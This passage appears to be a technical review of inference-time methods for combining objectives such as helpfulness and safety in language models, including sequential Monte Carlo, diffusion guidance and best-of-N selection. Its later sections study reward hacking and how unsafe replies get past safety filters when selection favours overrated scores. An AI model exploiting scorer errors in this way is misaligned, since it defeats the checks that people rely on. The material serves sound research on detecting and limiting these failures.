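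Researchers tested the first method on maths problems with an 8-billion-parameter model and rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. With the training algorithm GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, the method raised accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers from 701 to 619 tokens. With balanced weights, accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.5%. Changing the weights during training can lead to a better model, but the geometric limit still applies to a fixed set of finished replies, so no non-negative weights rank B first, however a program chooses them.

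### Whether one value should compensate for another

Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, object to weighted sums because, like those who favour hard limits, they think a high score on one value should not make up for a serious violation of another. When a security expert asks for code to analyse vulnerabilities, for example, a single combined score pushes the model towards either refusing or complying unsafely, when it could ask whether the expert has authorisation. They call for separate scores on each value, and for strict priorities or constraints where the stakes are high.

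They also tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting values, disagreement between affected groups or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses recognised and handled the difficulty properly. This is evidence that current models handle such cases badly, but the test did not vary how training combined the scores, so it cannot show that weighted sums cause this.

A weighted sum trades safety for helpfulness at a fixed rate. In the lock example, moving from C to B gains 0.4 in helpfulness and loses 0.6 in safety, while moving from B to A gains 0.6 and loses only 0.4. Any weights that favour the first move therefore also favour the second, so no weights can express the view that a partial answer is acceptable but full instructions are not. Randomising does not help, because it lets refusals to some users offset full answers to others.

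A strict priority for safety goes too far in the other direction. It would always choose C and let a safety difference of 0.001 outweigh any amount of helpfulness. The objection supports a minimum level of safety, with trade-offs allowed above it. Compensation is often harmless there, since most people would accept a slightly less friendly answer that was much more accurate. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a comparable combination. It normalises each reward separately, adjusts how the rewards are used for each prompt and adds a veto, though its veto is meant to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the rewards.

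A softer alternative is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which trains a system to arrange lists of recommendations, takes a weighted geometric mean of the normalised scores, so that a low score on any objective drags down the combined score. It raises scores near zero to a small floor, because a single zero would otherwise make the product zero. With a floor of 0.01 in the lock example, B wins at any safety weight between 0.2 and 0.8.

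A geometric mean is still a weighted sum, but of the logarithms of the scores, so each further loss of safety lowers the total by more than the last. The size of this penalty depends on the floor, so setting the floor means deciding how far helpfulness can make up for a complete lack of safety. With a floor of 0.1, B wins only at safety weights between 0.4 and 0.6, and with a floor of 0.2 it never wins.

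## Whether step-by-step combination gives the intended result

The tilted distribution gives every complete reply a probability, but most steering methods choose each token before the rest of the reply exists. Even with perfect scores and suitable weights, they can favour openings that the tilted distribution makes unlikely, and conflict between objectives makes this error worse.

### The exact next-token rule

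Let s be the text so far and v a candidate for the next token. Under the tilted distribution, the probability that a reply begins with s and then v is the sum over all replies y that begin that way:

p(s, v) ∝ Σ π(y) exp(R(y)/β)

The base model's probability for each of these replies is π(s) × π(v | s) × the probability of the ending. The factor π(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it disappears when the program rescales. That leaves

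p(v | s) ∝ π(v | s) · M(s, v)

where M(s, v) is the average of exp(R(y)/β) over all possible endings, each counted according to how likely the base model is to write it. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, derive this rule and show that M for an unfinished text is the average of M one token later. Taking β log M converts the result back to the scale of the scores, which gives the exact value of an opening.

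In the lock example with both weights at 1 and β at 0.1, the opening shared by A and B has an expected total score of 0.925 and an exact value of 0.96. The exact rule gives this opening a 73% probability, which matches the whole-reply formula. Using the expected total instead gives 65%. At β = 1, the two probabilities differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

No program can apply the exact rule directly, because M, like the normalising constant Z, covers far too many possible texts.

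### Why separate values do not add up

One shortcut is to compute the exact value for each objective separately and add the results using the user's weights. Suppose two objectives each have a weight of one half, and β is 1. If the reply opens with P, the base model is equally likely to finish it with scores of (2, 0) or (0, 2). If it opens with Q, the final scores are always (1.2, 1.2).

| Way of rating an opening | P | Q |
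|---|---|---|
| Exact value of the weighted total | 1 | 1.2 |
| Weighted sum of separate exact values | 1.43 | 1.2 |
| Weighted sum of expected scores | 1 | 1.2 |

Every ending of P has a weighted total of 1, so P's exact value is 1. Each objective's separate value after P is log((e² + e⁰)/2), or 1.43, and their equally weighted average is also 1.43. The shortcut therefore ranks P above Q, although every ending of Q is better. It overestimates P because it calculates each value as if later tokens will be steered towards that objective alone, and no ending of P can satisfy both objectives.

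Stronger steering makes the mistake worse. Suppose the base model is equally likely to open with P or Q, and β is 0.1. The exact rule chooses Q 88% of the time, while the shortcut chooses P 99.9% of the time. If the second score measures safety, half the shortcut's replies score zero for safety, compared with 6% under the exact rule.

MOD takes this shortcut even when its specialised models are perfect, because multiplying their next-token probabilities is the same as adding their separate exact values. When the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, Hölder's inequality guarantees that the shortcut never underestimates an opening's value, but the shortcut overestimates some openings more than others.

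Multiplying each score by its weight before taking the exponential reduces the error but does not remove it. P then gets 1.24, still more than Q. This version is exact when the objectives' scores vary independently across the possible endings, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. For example, adding would work for one objective about a reply's tone and another about its length if the two were independent. Conflicting objectives are not independent, because endings that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. For two objectives, the overestimate is roughly −w₁w₂/β times the covariance of their scores, which measures how far they rise and fall together. For P the covariance is −1, so the estimated error is 0.25, close to the actual 0.24.

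Controlled Decoding aims to estimate expected scores, which always add correctly, even when the objectives conflict. But the exact rule doesn't use expected scores. Suppose a third opening leads to a weighted total of 0 or 2 with equal probability. Its expected total is 1, which ranks it below Q, but its exact value at β = 1 is 1.43, which ranks it above Q. The exact value is higher because later steering can favour the ending that scores 2.

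### The critique of token-level guidance

ARGS has a more basic problem, because training a reward model on complete replies does not determine its scores for unfinished ones. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves this and gives the extreme case of a reward model that scores every finished reply correctly and every unfinished one as zero. This reward model has the lowest possible training loss, but steering with it leaves the base model unchanged until the last token.

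Rashid and colleagues' remedy, PARGS, trains the reward model on openings by cutting both replies in each pair to the same length and treating the opening of the preferred reply as preferred. The resulting scores are no longer arbitrary, but the steered model still does not follow a single tilted distribution. Rashid and colleagues show that each next-token probability is proportional to a ratio of two such distributions, one over openings of the current length and one over openings a token shorter, which need not agree with each other. They accept this to avoid a sum over endings that is impossible to compute.

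The table shows average rewards on 100 samples for each task. Standard errors were about 0.2 for the first two tasks and 0.1 or less for the third.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue | General requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 complete replies | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
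| DPO (retraining) | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

Training the reward model on openings clearly helped with summaries, where GPT-4 preferred PARGS to ARGS 73% of the time. In dialogue, the difference in reward was smaller than the standard error. Generating ten complete replies and keeping the highest-scoring one did far better than any token-level method on two of the three tasks, though it takes much more computation. None of these tests combined several rewards.

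Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise both PARGS and Controlled Decoding in a follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*. PARGS can underrate the opening of the best reply if the training data contain many poor replies with the same opening. Controlled Decoding can underrate it if the base model often continues that opening badly. In their example, one opening leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The expected rewards are 0 and 4, so Controlled Decoding favours the second, although only the first can lead to the best reply.

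Rashid and colleagues propose rating each partial text by its best possible completion. They argue that this value should not depend on the base model, since the method is supposed to improve that model. They train a reward model so that the value of a partial text equals the highest value it can have after one more token. The reward model scores every possible next token in one call, which cut the average time per summary from 19.4 seconds to 2.99 seconds.

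With a KL penalty, however, the base model's probabilities matter, because moving away from them is penalised. The exact value lies between the average and the maximum, approaching the maximum as β falls towards zero and the average as β grows. For the opening that leads to 6 or −6, it is 5.3 at β = 1, so the exact rule agrees with Rashid and colleagues. Once β is above about 3, the value falls below 4 and the exact rule selects the reliable opening. Maximum values do not add across objectives either. P's best score is 2 on each objective, so adding the weighted maximums would give it a value of 2, although none of its endings has a weighted total above 1.

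### Multiplying tokens and multiplying whole texts

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the same mismatch in a small experiment in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*. They looked for GPT-2 completions that were likely under both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They generated 200 completions by multiplying the next-token probabilities under the two prompts at each step. They then scored each completion by the token-level product that had produced it and by the product of its whole-text probabilities.

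The token-level product gave too much probability to phrases such as "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". The word "a" is a likely continuation of both prompts, so the product gives it a high probability at the first step, even though few phrases that start with it answer both well. As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-text product and 0.090 for the token-level product.

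This example uses one pair of prompts on an old model, but the mechanism is general. A steered assistant may likewise produce vague openings that are acceptable under every objective instead of specific ones that lead to a good compromise.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) can correct these errors by developing many partial replies at once. In the version that Zhao and colleagues describe, the program extends each partial reply by a token drawn from some convenient distribution q, often the base model itself. Each partial reply also has an importance weight, which is unrelated to the user's weights on the objectives. The program multiplies it by

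[π(v | s) / q(v | s)] · [ψ(s, v) / ψ(s)]

where ψ is an estimate of M, however rough. The first fraction corrects for drawing from q instead of π, and the second favours tokens that improve the outlook. From time to time the program resamples, drawing a new set of partial replies in proportion to their importance weights. Promising ones get copied, poor ones disappear, and the importance weights become equal again. At the last token, the program replaces the estimate with the true exp(R/β). Because of this last step, the results approach the tilted distribution as the number of partial replies grows, even when ψ is inaccurate.

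Suppose there are 100 partial replies, half opening with P and half with Q, with β at 1 and the faulty sum of separate values as the guide. The guide's ψ is 4.19 for P and 3.32 for Q, so resampling leaves about 56 replies with P and 44 with Q. At the end, the true ψ for P is found to be 2.72, so each P reply gets an importance weight of 0.65, while each Q reply keeps a weight of 1. P's share of the total weight is then 45%, as the whole-reply formula requires.

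This correction works only if some Q replies remain after resampling. At β = 0.1, the guide favours P by a factor of about 1,500. Resampling then removes every Q reply in more than nine runs out of ten, so the final step has nothing to correct in those runs.

In *Sampling for Quality*, Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how much looking ahead helps. Their program keeps 16 partial replies and reweights them using the score of the text so far. When resampling produces copies with low scores, the program proposes a new final block for each, writes two short continuations of each version, old and new, and uses the results to decide whether to switch. The table shows the share of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA).

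| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| SMC, score so far only | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| SMC with lookahead | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |

Looking ahead gave better results than scoring only the text so far in all nine combinations of model and test. The simpler version also cannot revise poor copies, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from looking ahead. For programming tasks, the steering score came from running unit tests, a kind of check that few other tasks provide. The method tested also reweights towards one target distribution and revises towards a slightly different one, so the guarantee for sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) does not fully cover it.

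Extra computation also helped more with lookahead. On 82 of the programming problems, best-of-N and the simpler SMC levelled off at 73% once they had 16 candidates. SMC with lookahead reached 94%, using about 144,000 tokens per problem. Best-of-N was a weak baseline because it chose the reply with the highest probability under the base model, not the highest reward.

Chan and colleagues used sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) to combine two prompts or two models. With ten partial replies, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on database queries rose from 36.9% with the better prompt to 41.9% with the product of two prompts. On sorting words, it rose from 37.1% to 41.2%. Phi-4 scored 26.2% on sorting words with the token-level product, no better than with the better prompt alone, and 28.5% with the SMC product, but the confidence intervals overlap. Combining prompts did not always help. For example, Qwen2.5-7B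 solved 84.8% of school mathematics problems with its better prompt and 77.2% with the product.

SMC can combine objectives using rules other than a weighted sum. Chan and colleagues also tried giving each text the lower of the two models' probabilities, and this rule did best overall. It resembles protecting the worst-served objective, but the experiments measured accuracy on tasks where both prompts had the same goal. No one has yet run a comparable test in which helpfulness and safety conflict.

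The additional time is moderate when the models share a tokenizer. For Llama, an ordinary reply took 0.33 seconds, the token-level product 1.93 seconds, and SMC 4.62 seconds with ten partial replies or 19.5 seconds with 75. Models with different tokenizers have to be combined byte by byte, which took 76 to 155 seconds.

### How accurate the estimates must be

Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, prove a limit on how much errors in ψ can affect the result. They compare each estimate with the average of the estimates one step later, which would be equal if ψ were perfect, and let ε be the largest relative gap. When a single reply is steered in T steps, the probability of any set of replies differs from the intended probability by at most 2Tε. Since probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, the bound is informative for a 200-step reply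 only if ε is below 0.25%.

Adding separate values can break this requirement in a single step. At β = 1, the sum gives ψ = 4.19 for P, which is 54% higher than the average of 2.72 one step later.

More computation cannot always make up for poor estimates. In the worst case, the work required by any sampling method grows at least in proportion to (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With 200 steps, this factor is about 1.9 if ε is 0.5%, but 330,000 if ε is 10%. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the work required by SMC grows only with the square of T.

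These are worst-case results, and the guarantee for SMC is very loose. Suppose no single step can change the estimate by more than a factor of two, and ε is 0.5%. The theorem then guarantees a difference below 0.1 over 200 steps only with about 25 million partial replies, whereas the experiments used 10 or 16. Ordinary prompts are probably much easier than the cases in the proof, but the theory does not show that a small number of partial replies is enough. Zhu and Lu also analyse a different correction, which generates whole replies one after another and accepts or rejects each using an exact ratio. The computation it needs grows much more slowly as the required accuracy increases.

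The mismatch also affects safety budgets, because LARA's weight is only a heuristic at the token level. However, Chittepu and colleagues note that LARA adds no approximation beyond the one token-level methods already make.

### The same problem in image generation

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At every step, a network estimates the direction in which to change the noisy image to make it more likely. This direction is the gradient of the log probability, which researchers call a score. To combine two objectives, a program can add the directions from two models at each step.

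Combining two models at each step does not generally sample from their product, for the same reason that separate values do not add for text. A noisy image could come from many clean ones, just as the opening of a text could have many endings. The exact direction depends on the average of exp(R/β) over those clean images, and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages.

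The order of combining and adding noise matters, as a one-dimensional example shows. If two bell curves each have a variance of 1, their product has a variance of 0.5, and adding noise with a variance of 1 raises it to 1.5. If the noise comes first, each curve has a variance of 2, and their product has a variance of 1. Adding the two directions follows this second, narrower distribution. The two distributions match only when the noise is gone, and by then the earlier steps have determined most of the image. As with text, adding would be exact if the two objectives varied independently across the clean images that could have produced each noisy one. An objective about the foreground and another about the background might nearly meet this condition.

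SMC is again one family of corrections. *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment (2026)* distinguishes methods that approximate the right direction from SMC methods, which reweight or resample whole paths to target the tilted distribution itself. SMC methods often judge a noisy image by scoring the network's prediction of the clean image, as *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment (2026)* describes. This prediction is an average of the possible clean images. If half of them show a cat and half a dog, the average is a blend, and its score may be a poor measure of either. Without such guidance at intermediate steps, the reward has no effect until the last step, a difficulty that *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo (2026)* describes for models that generate text by diffusion.

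Poor starting samples from the base model also limit SMC. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo (2026)* points out that when the target is far from what the base model usually produces, many samples start in low-reward regions, and reweighting corrects for this only afterwards.

Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, avoid the problem by changing the goal. They start with one trained model per objective. At each step, model i gives a bell-shaped distribution over the next, slightly cleaner image, with mean μ_i and variance σ_i². Their method combines these distributions as a product of experts, with user weights w_i that sum to 1:

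1/σ² = Σ w_i/σ_i²

μ = σ² Σ w_i μ_i/σ_i²

A model with a smaller variance has more influence on the combined mean. For example, if two equally weighted models have means of 0 and 1 and variances of 1 and 0.25, the combined mean is 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues prove that this introduces no approximation error, and report that it outperformed earlier ways of combining trained models in tests on the image generator Stable Diffusion. The proof concerns a goal defined for each step, which differs from the objective that defines the tilted distribution. The per-step goal is to maximise the expected final reward, assuming that the original model completes the remaining steps, minus a KL penalty for that step. Because expected rewards add, the combination follows the user's weights exactly for this goal. It would correctly rank Q above P, but it would also rank an opening with a total of 0 or 2 below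 Q, even when the whole-image formula would rank that opening higher.

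## Whether the scores stay accurate under selection

Even exact sampling from the tilted distribution gives the intended result only if the scores are accurate. Nearly every method for combining objectives relies on learned scores, and choosing high-scoring replies favours those whose scores overstate their quality. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the item's value. If selection goes far enough, true quality can fall while the scores keep rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

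### How selection inflates the winning score

Suppose N replies are equally good, and a scorer's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The reply with the highest score is then overrated on average by about 1.54σ when N is 10, 2.51σ when N is 100 and 3.24σ when N is 1,000. This error grows slowly but without limit, approaching σ√(2 log N) for very large N. Sampling from the tilted distribution also favors overrated replies. Weighting by exp(score/β) raises the average error from zero to σ²/β, so halving β doubles it.

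Real replies also differ in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that if quality and errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest-scoring reply's lead over the average divides between them in proportion to their variances. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 replies scores 3.55 above average, and half of that lead comes from quality. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, the lead grows to 5.61, but only 1.12 of it comes from quality. Errors of this kind reduce the benefit of selection, but more candidates still bring better replies.

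For quality to fall, the errors have to be worst among the highest scores. Suppose a scorer ranks the bottom 95% of replies perfectly, with quality rising evenly from 0 to 0.95, but the 5% it scores highest are worthless. The expected quality of the best of N replies is then

N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1)

This value is 0.45 for a single reply and peaks at 0.62 with four candidates. It then falls to 0.52 with ten and 0.07 with fifty, although the scorer ranks 95% of replies correctly.

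*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a reward model that ranked a long, step-by-step solution to a math problem about laundry at or near the top of 1,000 candidates, even though its answer was wrong. Sampling more candidates produces more unusual replies, and a reward model is least reliable on text unlike its training data.

### When several scores are added

Adding scores also adds their errors. If the errors are independent, the error in a weighted total has standard deviation √(Σ w_i² σ_i²). For two scorers with weights of 1 and the same σ, this is 1.41σ, so the total for the highest-scoring of 100 equally good replies is about 3.5σ too high. If both scorers always make the same error, for instance because both overrate long and confident replies, the total is about 5σ too high.

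An error in one score can also outweigh a correct score on another objective. In the lock example with a safety weight of 2, the full answer has a true total of 1 and the refusal has 2. Suppose the base model writes many versions of the full answer, and the helpfulness model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The refusals are all much alike, the helpfulness model scores them correctly, and the safety model makes no errors. A single full answer then has a 2% chance of outscoring the refusals. With 10 full answers among the candidates, the chance that at least one does is 21%, and with 100 it is 90%. A safety floor would prevent this by removing every full answer before the program compares helpfulness.

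Errors in a cost model affect safety budgets too. LARA sets the weight λ so that the expected cost measured by the cost model meets the budget. If the model's errors are normal with standard deviation σ and independent of everything else, the true cost of the selected replies exceeds the measured cost by λσ²/β. With λ at 2, β at 1 and σ at 0.3, the gap is 0.18, so a budget of 0.5 results in a true cost of 0.68. A stricter budget requires a larger λ, which widens the gap.

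### Where true quality peaks

Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences and selected replies using the proxies' scores. With best-of-N, the gold score first rose and then fell according to the formula

d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and a and b depend on the proxy. They chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores.

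How much selection a given amount of data can support remained unclear. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the replies as having independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain over the base model cannot exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the base model cannot raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation. For best-of-N, K is roughly log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates. But the gain grows very slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit by only about 10%, even if every reply is relevant to every prompt.

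The proof assumes that comparing two replies gives no information about a third, but real reward models generalise from one comparison to other replies. A scaling law of this form still fitted the experimental results, with R² between 97% and 99%. The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, as N grows, the expected true reward of best-of-N changes direction at most once. It can rise and then fall, or fall from the start, in which case any selection does harm. They tested this on 800 prompts with 12,600 replies each, using proxies with 44 million parameters and a gold model trained on human preferences. The reward rose and then fell with some of the proxies. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise derives an optimal number of samples in a simplified mathematical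 model, provided the scorer is far enough from the true standard.

No gold model is needed when questions have known answers. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, using three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. With up to 16 candidates per step, selecting by the model's own confidence left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points. Selecting with a trained process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points in the same search.

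They also derive a maximum useful number of candidates,

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

where Δ is the quality gap between correct and incorrect candidates. At a gap of 2.33σ this is about 16. However, the derivation assumes that only one candidate is correct, however many there are. If a fixed share of candidates were correct, accuracy would keep rising under the same normal errors. The losses in the experiment therefore suggest that confidence scores actively favoured some wrong steps. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) makes the corresponding point about success: the tail-competition analysis shows that best-of-N can keep improving if correct answers dominate the very highest scores.

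### Unsafe replies that pass a filter

Competition among candidates can also undermine a hard safety limit. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that discard replies a safety model rejects and return the most helpful of the rest. If the safety model wrongly accepts a few unsafe replies, the system may return one of them because it scores highest for helpfulness. Suppose 1% of replies are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher for helpfulness than every safe reply. The system then returns an unsafe reply 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

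Selection can favor unsafe replies even when they are worse on average. In a toy simulation, the filter accepted safe replies with a true reward of 0.8 and far fewer unsafe ones with a true reward of 0.2. The reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe replies and 1.0 on the unsafe ones. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 8,192, the share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% to 99.96%. The noise test of value-filtered decoding does not cover this case because it did not concentrate errors on unsafe text.

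Wachi and colleagues then sampled 256 replies from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 filtered the replies, one of two reward models ranked them, and a separate classifier judged whether the selected reply was safe. The table gives the share of selected replies that the classifier judged unsafe.

| Reward model | 1 candidate | 256 candidates | No safe reply had passed | An unsafe reply outscored the safe ones |
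|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the result for 256 candidates by cause, with small differences due to rounding. Both rows used the same candidates and filter, so the helpfulness model alone determined whether more selection made the system safer or less safe. A developer therefore has to test a safety filter with the reward model that will rank the replies it accepts, as well as checking the filter's accuracy on its own.

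### Limiting the selection

The simplest remedy is to consider fewer candidates. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate against the base model. They agree that too large an N causes over-optimisation, and offer a variant whose guarantee does not weaken as N grows. But a win rate measures only how often a reply is better, not by how much, so a dangerous answer that loses a comparison counts the same as a slightly dull one that does.

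Choosing N requires knowing where true quality peaks. HedgeTune, proposed by Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores to find the setting at which expected true quality stops rising. It can tune N or the temperature of soft best-of-N. In one test, the proxy's scores were wrong only for the 5% of replies it rated highest. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft best-of-N had a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-N. The calibration happens only once, but someone has to supply the true scores. For several objectives, it would have to cover the user's chosen weighted total, since changing the weights changes which errors selection favours.

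Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain why N is a poor control. Their bound on the shortfall from the best attainable reward has one term that shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply. The other grows as √N times the scorer's typical error. Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, draws replies with probability

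π(y) · max(0, (r(y) − t)/β)

where t is a cutoff chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. A reply that scores 10β above the cutoff becomes ten times as likely as under the base model. In the tilted distribution, raising a reply's score by 10β multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Under the gentler rule, an overrated reply can gain much less.

The next table shows the percentage change in Phi-3-Mini's accuracy under both methods, relative to the unsteered model. Best-of-N used 8,192 candidates. GSM8K and MATH test mathematics, and the MMLU questions covered mathematics and chemistry.

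| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

With OASST, the smallest reward model, pessimism avoided all or most of the harm that best-of-N caused on GSM8K and MMLU, but many of the differences in the table were not statistically significant. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for each case but kept N fixed. Changing the reward model made a much larger difference than changing the selection rule.

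Wachi and colleagues apply the same rule after a safety filter. They prove that the share of unsafe replies stays within a limit that does not depend on N, but the rule cannot remove unsafe replies that the filter has accepted. Restraining a reward model makes the system less safe when the model ranks safe replies above unsafe ones. With Skywork and 256 candidates, the rule returned unsafe replies 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary selection.

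### Penalising uncertain scores

Another approach lowers the scores that are most likely to be wrong. Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical replies from the base model. Its prediction error is larger on unusual text, so they subtract a multiple of that error from the reward. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

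| Task | Reward only: peak | At 512 | Reward and penalty: peak | At 512 | Penalty only: peak | At 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 13.6 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K, the task whose training questions were used to train the small network. On the two harder tasks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the penalty made the reward model less harmful but not useful. Some of the improvement may come from formatting, since the penalty favours replies in a familiar format and the wrong laundry solution did not present its answer in the required format.

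Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety but did not test this. A fluent explanation of how to open a lock is not unusual text, so penalizing unusual text might barely change its score. Swiss-Knife's pairwise comparison also allows for uncertainty, although shuffling its uncertainty estimates made almost no difference. Tulane University's *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Fine-Tuning and Decoding* proposes estimating the uncertainty of both reward and cost scores and adapting generation to it, but this is still a plan.

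### Using several scorers for each objective

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same objective. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. The average gives no protection when one model greatly overrates a reply. Taking the lowest score does protect against this, as long as at least one model does not overrate the reply. For cost models, the equivalent is to take the highest cost.

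How much an ensemble helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If K scorers each have an error of standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

σ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

Averaging five independent scorers reduces the overrating of the best of 100 equally good replies from 2.51σ to 1.12σ. If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five reduces it only to 1.94σ, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 1.77σ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that a growing ensemble converges on its members' average reward, including any bias they share.

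In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors on some kinds of reply. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning.

Taking the strictest judgement can also reject more safe replies. Suppose five safety models each miss 5% of unsafe replies and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, all five miss an unsafe reply about three times in ten million, but at least one rejects a safe reply 23% of the time. If they all make the same errors, both rates stay at 5%. Using five models for each of three objectives also means running fifteen scorers.

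### Judges that hide the trade-off

Errors in a judge's ratings can hide a change in the balance between objectives. When Chittepu and colleagues evaluated LARA, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the replies for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10, and they scored the same two qualities with dedicated reward and cost models. Across all methods and weights, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.73 in GPT-4o-mini's ratings but 0.13 in the dedicated models' scores. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to treat the two as a single measure of quality.

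If a judge reports overall quality as the score for both helpfulness and harmlessness, its scores would not show the effect of changing the weights. Suppose one system deserves 8 for helpfulness and 4 for harmlessness, and another deserves the reverse. The judge would give both systems 6 on each objective. This could explain why GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed when LARA's safety weight did.

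Chittepu and colleagues therefore recommend the dedicated models for measuring the trade-off. But a low correlation does not show that those models are accurate, since the two qualities may occur together in some of these replies. The dedicated models also come from the research group that created BeaverTails, the dataset used to train LARA's scorers, so the models and the scorers may share some errors. Another of that group's reward models favoured unsafe replies in the tests by Wachi and colleagues.

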